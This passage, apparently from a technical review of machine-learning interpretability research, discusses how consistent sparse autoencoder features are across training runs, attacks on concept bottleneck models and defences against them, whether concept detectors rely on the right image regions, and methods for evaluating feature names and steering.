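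The type of SAE also mattered. The table's third column gives the share of the variation in GPT-2's activations that each SAE reconstructed. JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold, and HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE for several values of k at once.

| SAE type | Active latents | Variation reconstructed | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
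| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 penalty gave by far the most stable features but the worst reconstruction, even compared with a TopK SAE that used half as many latents. More training made the main TopK SAE more stable, but the unstable share of its features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

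### Different axes in the same space

A feature can fail to reappear for two reasons. The second SAE may have missed that part of the activations, or it may have described the same part with different axes. Suppose one run has separate latents for red beaks, hooked beaks and long tails, represented by three perpendicular directions. Another run learns these mixtures of the same directions:

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3

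The mixtures are also perpendicular to each other and have length 1, but none has a similarity above 0.67 with any of the original directions. At a threshold of 0.7, the two runs share no features, even though their features span the same three-dimensional space.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in real SAEs. The unstable features of each run occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions among one run's unstable features accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. They also built artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time because many sets of axes describe a plane equally well. They acknowledge that this shows the mechanism can produce instability, but not that it explains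 every unstable feature in a language model.

This is the same rotation problem that made the seed so important for disentangled VAEs. Sparsity removes the ambiguity for many features, but not for groups of many features that share a few dimensions. For such a group, interpreting the whole subspace may work better than naming each latent.

### Attempts to make runs agree

One remedy is to train several SAEs, pool their features, remove near-duplicates and keep the ones that recur most often. Gerasimov and colleagues used these features to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. The drawback is that this method requires training several SAEs to produce one.

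In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tried a method that takes less compute, an L2 penalty equal to the sum of the squared weights. Their SAEs kept every decoder column at length 1, so in practice the penalty acted only on the encoder. On Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of active features that recurred across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%.

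But the penalty also left about 90% of the latents dead. In one penalised SAE, 1,699 of 16,384 latents survived, and about 600 of those (35%) were shared. Without the penalty, about 330 latents would be shared, or 2% of the full dictionary. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage, which went up mainly because most of the unshared latents had died. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly finds a suitable dictionary size, but they haven't yet compared the penalised SAE with an unpenalised one of about 1,500 latents. The starting figure of under 2% is also far below the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on a related model, so such percentages depend heavily on how researchers train the SAEs.

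The surviving features were somewhat more useful for steering the model's text. A language model judged 13.0% of the steering attempts successful, up from 6.3%. This comparison excludes features that lacked a valid description, including 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised SAE.

For vision models, *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each dictionary column to be a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights that add up to 1. An ordinary SAE can put a column anywhere. If the activations were (1, 0) and (0, 1), an archetypal SAE could have a column at (0.3, 0.7) but not at (1, −1). Using every activation would take too much computation, so the method averages 32,000 cluster centres instead. A relaxed version, RA-SAE, lets each column move a short distance from its average.

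They measured stability as the average similarity after one-to-one matching over four runs. These are their results for the image model DINOv2, using dictionaries of 2,000 concepts:

| Method | Average similarity between runs | Variation reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.71 | 83.9% |
| TopK SAE | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| Convex NMF, an older method | 0.93 | 55.5% |
| RA-SAE | 0.93 | 89.3% |

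RA-SAE was as stable as the older method and reconstructed the activations almost as well as TopK. Fel and colleagues found that changing 5% or 10% of the training data made ordinary SAEs about as unstable as changing the seed did.

Runs can also agree because they share a starting point. In the published pseudocode for RA-SAE, the averaging weights start at fixed values instead of random ones. If the runs also use the same cluster centres, they all begin with the same dictionary, which might account for part of the 0.93. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about another study that matched SAEs from neighbouring layers of one model, because those SAEs had all started from the same seed.

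Fel and colleagues also made collages of four objects drawn from a known set and checked how accurately a single latent could detect each object. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 0.81 for TopK and 0.94 for RA-SAE. When the set contains 20 objects, a latent that never fires is already right 80% of the time, so the improvement is larger than it looks. This is better evidence than agreement between runs that the restriction helps an SAE find real objects, at least in artificial images with a dictionary of exactly the right size.

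### Are these the network's own concepts?

The seed studies are strong evidence against treating any single SAE as a complete list of the features a network uses. Some researchers had hoped SAEs would provide such a list, so that they could check whether a network has a dangerous feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not an exhaustive inventory of features that the network "truly" uses. If an SAE for the bird classifier has no "red beak" latent, the classifier may still represent red beaks, and an SAE trained with another seed might have one.

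Stable features, those that recur across seeds, are more likely to reflect something the network learned. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of these SAEs' features could still score well, but very few of the features were stable. A convincing name is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the feature.

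Recurrence across seeds doesn't prove that a latent matches its name, because all the runs minimise the same loss and can share the same error. For example, the sparsity penalty favours feature absorption whatever the seed, so a "red beak" latent that fails to activate on cardinals could appear in every run.

Concept labels make comparison across runs much simpler. The "red beak" unit of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) has the same position and target in every run, so it needs no matching. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary CBM on the CUB bird dataset with three seeds. Its average concept AUC was 89.8%, with a standard deviation of only 0.14 points. The close agreement between independently trained CBMs in the leakage experiments suggests that how CBMs use their concepts can be stable too.

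Labelled concepts are thus more stable across seeds in the way that matters most to a user, since each name keeps the same target. But an AUC isn't comparable with a percentage of matched features, and two CBMs with equal AUCs may make mistakes on different photographs. None of these studies trained CBMs and SAEs on the same images and compared how often their units agreed from run to run. Labels also don't stabilise the unlabelled parts of a model, such as a spare unit meant to learn a missing concept.

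### Small changes to the input

Two photographs that look the same to a person should get nearly the same explanation. The self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which multiply each learned concept h by a relevance θ that depends on the input, build a version of this requirement into training. Near any input x₀, the relevances should satisfy

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

for some constant L. If L is 2 and the concept values of two similar photographs differ by 0.01, the relevances may differ by at most 0.02. Gradient descent can't easily enforce this bound directly, so the network uses the gradient penalty described earlier as a substitute. The full loss is

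L_task + λL_θ + ξL_h

where L_θ is the gradient penalty, L_h is the error in reconstructing the input from the concepts, and λ and ξ set their weights. A larger λ gives up some accuracy for steadier relevances.

The bound doesn't limit how much the concepts themselves can change. If a barely visible change to the input moves a concept's value from 0.1 to 0.9, the bound allows the relevances to change by as much as 1.6. The penalty therefore keeps the explanation stable only if the concept detectors are stable.

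In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) attacked the concept detectors by searching for the image change that most altered the predicted concepts. No pixel could change by more than a small amount, and the final label had to stay the same. An erasure attack removes concepts the model had detected, an introduction attack adds concepts it hadn't, and a confounding attack does both.

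Suppose a CBM computes the cardinal's score as 3 × red beak + 3 × crest, and the nearest rival has a score of 3. With concept scores of 0.6 for "red beak" and 0.9 for "crest", the cardinal gets 4.5. If an attack lowers "red beak" to 0.4, below the usual cut-off of 0.5, the explanation no longer lists a red beak. The model still predicts a cardinal, with a score of 3.9, so a user who monitored only the species labels would not notice the change.

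In a medical example from Sinha and colleagues, an attack makes a model predict large bone spurs from a knee X-ray without changing the predicted severity of arthritis. A doctor who trusted the predicted concepts might prescribe drugs or surgery for a problem that doesn't exist.

In one study, jointly trained models were easier to attack than sequentially trained ones. The researchers expected this because joint training lets the task loss influence the concepts, which can then pick up accidental correlations with the label. Their defence trains the concept encoder alone for the first half of training, then the whole model at a lower learning rate, and adds attacked images to the training data.

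*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes the opposite attack, which changes the label while keeping every concept prediction the same. The algorithm alters the image step by step to increase the classification error. Whenever a concept is about to flip, it cancels or reverses the changes to the pixels responsible. The attack can't work on a model that passes only hard 0s and 1s to its label predictor, because identical concepts then give identical labels. It can work if the label predictor receives soft scores or information that bypasses the concepts, so leakage also makes models vulnerable to this attack.

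Attackers can also tamper with training. Sinha and Zhang describe backdoor attacks in which a particular combination of concept values triggers a label the attacker has chosen. One proposed defence takes a majority vote among several simpler classifiers.

Some evidence suggests that concept labels help against manipulation. *Birds look like cars* (2025) argues that CBMs resist a manipulation that fools ProtoViT, a network that compares images with learned prototypes, because CBMs are trained to match concept labels. It also suggests that people could spot a backdoor more easily by comparing named concepts with the image. But it predicts that more sophisticated attacks will work on concept embeddings and automatically generated labels.

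Adversarial attacks also change the concepts that researchers discover in ordinary classifiers. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024), attacks that made a classifier mistake a fire truck for a taxi changed the importance of the discovered concepts, and strong attacks replaced some concepts with new ones. These attacks were meant to change the label, while those of Sinha and colleagues had to preserve it, so the results don't show which kind of concept is more robust.

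### When new photographs differ from the training data

An expert's corrections should be most useful when conditions change, since a person can often recognise a red beak in a photograph that is too noisy for the network. To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected concepts in images with noise, blur, lower resolution or changed backgrounds. They also took models trained on handwritten digits and tested them on digits in real-world colour images.

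Once an expert had corrected every concept, an ordinary CBM was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones. A concept embedding model (CEM) remained much less accurate on the noisy images, because the vectors it uses after a correction are still computed from the noisy image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this problem leakage poisoning.

Their alternative, MixCEM, tries to keep the extra information only while it is reliable. It gives each concept two fixed vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", which are the same for every image. To each it adds a residual r computed from the image:

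c = c_fixed + (1 − H(p̂))r

Here p̂ is the predicted probability of the concept and H is its entropy in bits, which ranges from 0 for a certain prediction to 1 at p̂ = 0.5. Suppose the fixed vector for "red beak" is (2, 0) and the residual is (0.4, 0.6). At p̂ = 0.9, the entropy is 0.47 and the result is (2.21, 0.32). At p̂ = 0.5, the residual disappears and the result is (2, 0). Shrinking the residual helps on unfamiliar images, where concept predictions tend to be less certain, but a confident wrong prediction would keep its misleading residual.

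Two additions to training make the fixed vectors useful by themselves. One is a loss for predicting the label from the true concepts and the fixed vectors alone. The other randomly drops residuals, so the label predictor can't rely on them.

On clean CUB images, with a quarter of the dataset's concepts, MixCEM was 74.5% accurate, compared with 74.4% for the CEM and 56.5% for the ordinary CBM. On noisy images, it made much better use of corrections than other models that let extra information through. The largest improvements were on animal photographs with only a tenth of the concepts labelled, at about 48% over CEMs and 41% over IntCEMs, which are CEMs trained to use corrections.

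Without corrections, no model was close to robust. When noise corrupted 5% of the pixels in the bird photographs, accuracy fell to 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the CEM. MixCEM's 5.6-point advantage is small compared with the loss of about 45 points caused by the noise.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also used TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which each species appears against a typical background during training but not during testing. When the list of concepts was incomplete, MixCEM was more than 10 points more accurate than IntCEM after experts corrected every concept. When the list was complete and experts made no corrections, ProbCBM did better than MixCEM. ProbCBM also represents concepts with vectors that are the same for every image, which may prevent the background from influencing the answer.

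If an image is so noisy that even an expert can't recognise a concept, nobody can correct that concept for MixCEM, and the model's residual may still do harm. When the concept list was incomplete, correcting every available concept didn't always restore the accuracy MixCEM had on clean images.

These experiments test concept accuracy less thoroughly than they test corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tabulate concept AUCs only for familiar images, where MixCEM's AUC was usually slightly lower than the best model's. The greater uncertainty on noisy images suggests that concept predictions get worse, but it doesn't show by how much or for which concepts.

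The comparison also leaves out bottlenecks built from SAE latents. The nearest case is CIFAR-10, for which a pretrained model supplied 143 concept labels. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, MixCEM after corrections was less accurate than a classifier given only the corrected concepts, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute to errors in the labels. To test whether labelled or discovered concepts are more robust to a shift, researchers would have to train both kinds of model on the same photographs, apply the same changes, and check each concept against labels for the changed images.

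## Whether learned concepts mean what their names say

A concept detector can be accurate and consistent across training runs while responding to the wrong property. Suppose every red-beaked bird in the training photographs has a crest, and no other bird does. A "red beak" unit that detects crests would then get every label right, including on test photographs from the same source, but it would fail on red-beaked birds without crests.

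The correlation needn't be perfect. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, give a bound for a detector that uses only other concepts and no evidence of its own. Its error is at most

α + (1 − β)^s

Here s is the number of other concepts that predict this one. Each appears in at least a share β of the photographs, and its predictions are wrong at most a share α of the time. Suppose five concepts each appear in half of the photographs and predict "red beak" correctly 98% of the time. The bound is 0.02 + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.05, where the second term is the chance that none of the five appears, if they appear independently. A detector could therefore be 95% accurate without using the beak.

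The CUB bird dataset makes this especially easy, because its species-level labels let a network recognise the species and look up the concepts.

### Where concept detectors look

A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect a chosen output. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made such maps for the concept scores of concept bottleneck models (CBMs) trained on CUB. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. The maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three saliency methods they used.

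Both results held for independently and jointly trained models. In independent training the species loss never reaches the encoder, so that loss can't be the only cause. A more likely cause is that all images of a species have the same concept labels. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) used a different saliency method and reports similar maps, which often highlighted the bird's eye. Its models could also predict that a bill was shorter than the head without visual information from the bill.

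Saliency maps are approximations, though, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods don't suit concept bottlenecks. A more direct test is to change part of the image and measure how the score changes.

### Covering the right part and the wrong part

Raman and colleagues covered the part of the image that a concept describes, then an unrelated part. If a "tail colour" unit responds to the tail, covering the tail should change the unit's score and covering the head should not. The table gives the average change in concept scores, which range from 0 to 1. The synthetic images contain triangles and squares, and COCO contains everyday scenes. CEM stands for concept embedding model.

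| Images | Model | Concept's own part covered | Unrelated part covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes | CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Synthetic shapes | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, covering one part of the bird rather than another made almost no difference to the predictions of the concept bottleneck model (CBM). In one photograph, its prediction of tail colour stayed the same when the tail was completely hidden. A CBM trained on synthetic images, in which the shape on the left gives no information about the shape on the right, did much better, so the architecture can learn to use the correct region.

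A harsher test gave worse results even on the synthetic shapes. Raman and colleagues searched for the changes outside a concept's region that most altered its score, with no limit on their size. The score moved by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Depth mattered more than the number of weights or the size of the area each unit could respond to. But when they covered an unrelated shape, a seven-layer CBM's scores moved by only 0.052. The harsher test shows that someone can fool the detector by changing the image outside the region, but it doesn't show that the detector normally relies on the other shape.

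Raman and colleagues consider CEMs a promising remedy because this kind of search moved CEM scores by 0.72 instead of 1.00. But the masking results are evidence against that view. On synthetic shapes, masking an unrelated part changed the CEM's scores almost as much as masking the right one. On CUB, masking either part barely changed them, so stable scores don't show that a CEM is better at detecting the right part.

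Results from Saralajew and colleagues support this reading. When they blurred the body part that each concept describes, a CEM's concept scores fell by an average of 0.034, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so a person watching the concept scores would miss most of what had changed the prediction. They also cite Jeon and others, who found that label-free CBMs kept 87–90% of a concept's score after its region was deleted.

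### What the labels teach a detector to use

One could try to solve the problem by limiting how much of the image each detector can use. Saralajew and colleagues did this with the network described earlier, which computes each concept score from a single 33-by-33-pixel patch. Because the network takes the highest score over all patches, they could find exactly which patch produced each score without a saliency method.

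With species-level labels, 80% of the head concepts had their highest score near the head, but only 18% of the body concepts had theirs near the body. The network often used the head, which is very distinctive, to predict wings, tails and bodies. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring another part lowered the scores of that part's concepts by only 0.135.

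Labels for individual photographs gave more even results for heads (59%) and bodies (46%), but only 8% for tails and 4% for legs. A small patch limits how much evidence a detector can use at once, but the labels determine which patch is most useful.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, used pictures of three playing cards to test the effect of labels. The concepts were the individual cards, and the task was to name the poker hand. For each concept's saliency map, they measured what share of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the correct one. A detector that did not distinguish between the cards would score about a third.

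When the cards appeared in many combinations, most concepts scored between 70% and 80%. A network trained without concept labels scored 30–40%. Furby and colleagues then made a version with only 11 cards, in which each type of hand always contained the same three cards. Most concepts had low scores in this version, even though average concept accuracy was 99.99%, slightly higher than before. The two and four of hearts always appeared together, so the labels could not separate them. The four of clubs appeared in two hands, and its detector did use the right card.

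The evidence from chest X-rays was weaker. With separate labels for each X-ray, the maps for different findings highlighted different areas, and many overlapped with outlines drawn by radiologists, but the average share of relevance inside the outlines stayed below 40%. With labels shared by a whole class, the maps highlighted similar areas for every finding. Raman and colleagues also found that training on more combinations of concepts made detectors less sensitive to changes in other parts of the image. Varied combinations therefore seem at least as important as a new architecture, though they may be hard to collect when concepts naturally occur together, as hooked beaks and strong talons do.

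Two newer designs train the model directly to locate concepts in the image. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) learns a typical image feature for each concept and uses it to find the region from which to predict that concept. It reports better localisation with comparable classification accuracy. *SL-CBM* (2026) aims for saliency maps that leave the concept visible when used to mask the image. A map of the whole bird would meet this requirement for "red beak", so the map also has to be small.

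### When the labels come from another model

A detector trained on automatic labels can also learn the labelling model's mistakes. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) argue that consistent mistakes matter more than frequent ones. Suppose a labelling model gets "clouds" wrong at random in 10% of photographs. With enough data, a detector would learn a score of 0.9 for cloudy photographs and 0.1 for clear ones, which still separates them perfectly. If the labelling model instead marks "clouds" in every photograph that shows sky, the detector learns to detect sky.

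Some methods avoid this by learning concepts from a separate, carefully labelled set of images, but wings may look different in those images. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate the risk by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The more easily it succeeds, the higher their upper limit on the concept error. A high limit allows a large error but doesn't prove there is one.

Task accuracy won't reveal either fault. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that even random concepts can preserve everything a classifier needs. Suppose a network's activations depend on only two numbers, a and b, and its "concepts" are s = 2a + b and t = a − b. The last layer can recover a = (s + t)/3 and b = (s − 2t)/3 and classify exactly as the original network did. In general, m random concepts are enough if the activations vary in only m independent directions. Debole and colleagues add that concept accuracy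 isn't strongly correlated with other measures of concept quality, such as disentanglement, so no single score can replace the rest.

### Names that fit only the strongest activations

Concepts found after training pose a different problem because someone has to guess their names. Researchers often have a language model propose a name from the inputs that activate a unit most. To score the name, they can give it alone to a second model, which predicts how strongly the unit will respond to new inputs. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. The 2023 OpenAI project that found so few readable neurons in GPT-2 XL scored its explanations this way.

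A poor name for a latent can still score well. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 of 10,000 photographs, with an activation of 10 on 50 of them and 1 on the other 950. Red beaks appear in all 50 of the photographs with high activation, 95 of those with low activation, and no others. If the second model predicts a high activation for red beaks and zero for everything else, its predictions have a correlation of 0.63 with the actual activations, which looks respectable. Yet 855 of the 1,000 photographs that activate the latent show no red beak, and they account for 59% of its total activation.

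The correlation is high because it gives large activations much more weight than small ones. A fairer test would sample photographs at every level of activation and report how many fit the name. It would also check for feature absorption, which can keep a latent from activating on an entire species. It also helps to compare the results with those from an untrained network, since descriptions of its features can score well too.

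### Tests with people

Psychophysics, the study of how people's judgements depend on what they perceive, can test whether people can predict what activates a unit without having to name it. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly. Participants then chose which of two new images would activate it more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers collected more than 120,000 responses covering 767 units in nine models, and found that larger models and larger training sets didn't make units easier to predict. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the network that contains the V-shape neuron.

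This usefully measures whether a person can work out from examples what a unit will do. But when the images come from the two extremes, it can have the same weakness as automated scores. In the red-beak example, a participant who compared one of the 50 strongest photographs with an inactive one would be right every time and learn nothing about the 950 in between.

Explanations from prototype networks such as ProtoPNet rely on people accepting that two image patches are alike. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) by altering images instead of surveying people. They found that the network's similarity scores could differ sharply from what a person would call similar. Both deliberately crafted changes and the faint traces left by JPEG compression misled the matching.

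*HIVE* (2021) tested prototype networks and other visual explanations on nearly 1,000 participants. In one task, participants used the explanations to try to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. In another, they rated how far they agreed with a prototype network's intermediate steps, such as matching two patches. The explanations made people more inclined to trust a prediction even when it was wrong, and didn't help them enough to tell which predictions were correct.

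*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) disputes the design of the HIVE study. It argues that people's ratings on fine scales are unreliable when the quality being rated is vague. It also criticizes HIVE for treating every piece of an explanation as interpretable by itself, and for sorting the prototypes by class and hiding the activation values when many prototype networks use prototypes and values from all classes together.

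The complaint about ratings applies mainly to judgements of similarity, and less to the task of spotting wrong predictions, where each answer is right or wrong. The missing activation values could affect both tasks, since people might have trusted a match less if they had known it was weak. Repeating the study with and without those values would show how much they matter.

Studies of concept bottlenecks often evaluate explanations by asking people which one they prefer. The method of Gong and colleagues did well on this test even though it explained a Tibetan terrier by its stripes. A more informative test would be to hide the image, show people only the concept scores, and ask them to predict which properties the image has.

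### Changing one concept without changing others

Known concepts allow a stricter test of features discovered in language models. If a feature stands for positive sentiment, increasing it should make the text more positive without changing its tense or subject. Mueller and colleagues tested this on their generated sentences, whose four concepts are known.

By the usual measures, the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had separated these concepts well. Most features carried information about only one concept. Each concept was spread over many features, though, and it generally took about ten of them to predict it as well as possible. Mueller and colleagues then chose the feature most correlated with each concept, set it to five times its highest normal activation, and used classifiers on the model's last layer to measure what changed.

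The intended concept usually became more likely, but so did others. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the total effect on all unrelated ones. These are the average scores when the correlation between two of the concepts in the training data was only 0.1:

| SAE type | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Trained on differences between sentences | 0.29 | 0.37 |

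A score of 0.29 means that the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. That total covers seven to nine other concept values, such as "past tense" or "news", so the average side effect would be somewhat less than half the size of the intended one. For TopK on Pythia, the average would be about 15% of the intended effect.

The side effects were at least predictable. Mueller and colleagues found that the effects of increasing two features add together in nearly every case. For example, if increasing "science" raises the measure of positive sentiment by 1 and increasing "positive" raises it by 3, increasing both raises it by almost exactly 4. Two features can therefore act without interfering with each other even though each changes several concepts.

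This may be partly because the feature that best detects a concept in the input isn't the one that controls it in the output. The name can then correctly describe what activates the feature but not what the feature does. Steering at five times the highest activation may also exaggerate the problem, since no ordinary sentence activates a feature that strongly. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that testing four concepts in artificial sentences can't show how often steering goes wrong in normal use.

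### When human concepts conflict with learned ones

A mismatch can also arise because people's list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, illustrate this with someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distances from the North Pole and the South Pole. On the Earth's surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other, but a diver who goes deeper gets closer to both. Without the concept of depth, the two distances seem to contradict each other.

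Parisini and colleagues detect such cases by comparing the concepts in a CBM with the features an SAE finds in the same activations. They call two known concepts and one discovered feature "frustrated" if the signs of their pairwise similarities are inconsistent. For example, suppose the two distances have a similarity of −0.4 with each other, and similarities of −0.5 and −0.4 with a feature for depth. Since both distances have negative similarity with depth, their similarity with each other should seemingly be positive, but it is negative. The strength of the frustration is the product 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

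Ordinary cosine similarity doesn't work well here because it counts differences irrelevant to the task. Parisini and colleagues weight each direction by how much it affects the predictions of an opaque model, using inputs about which that model is uncertain. In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth, this measure showed significantly higher frustration for the round one (p = 0.005), while the ordinary version showed no significant difference (p = 0.12). They also report frustration in real language and vision tasks, where adding the missing concept changed how the model represented the existing ones.

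If the opaque model responds to the same single direction for every input, as a linear classifier does, the signs always fit together, and the measure's formula gives a score of zero whatever concepts are missing. The score also depends on which features the SAE finds, and those can change with the seed. A high score is therefore best used to choose which unnamed feature to examine next. Someone still has to work out what that feature responds to and whether "depth" is the right name for it.
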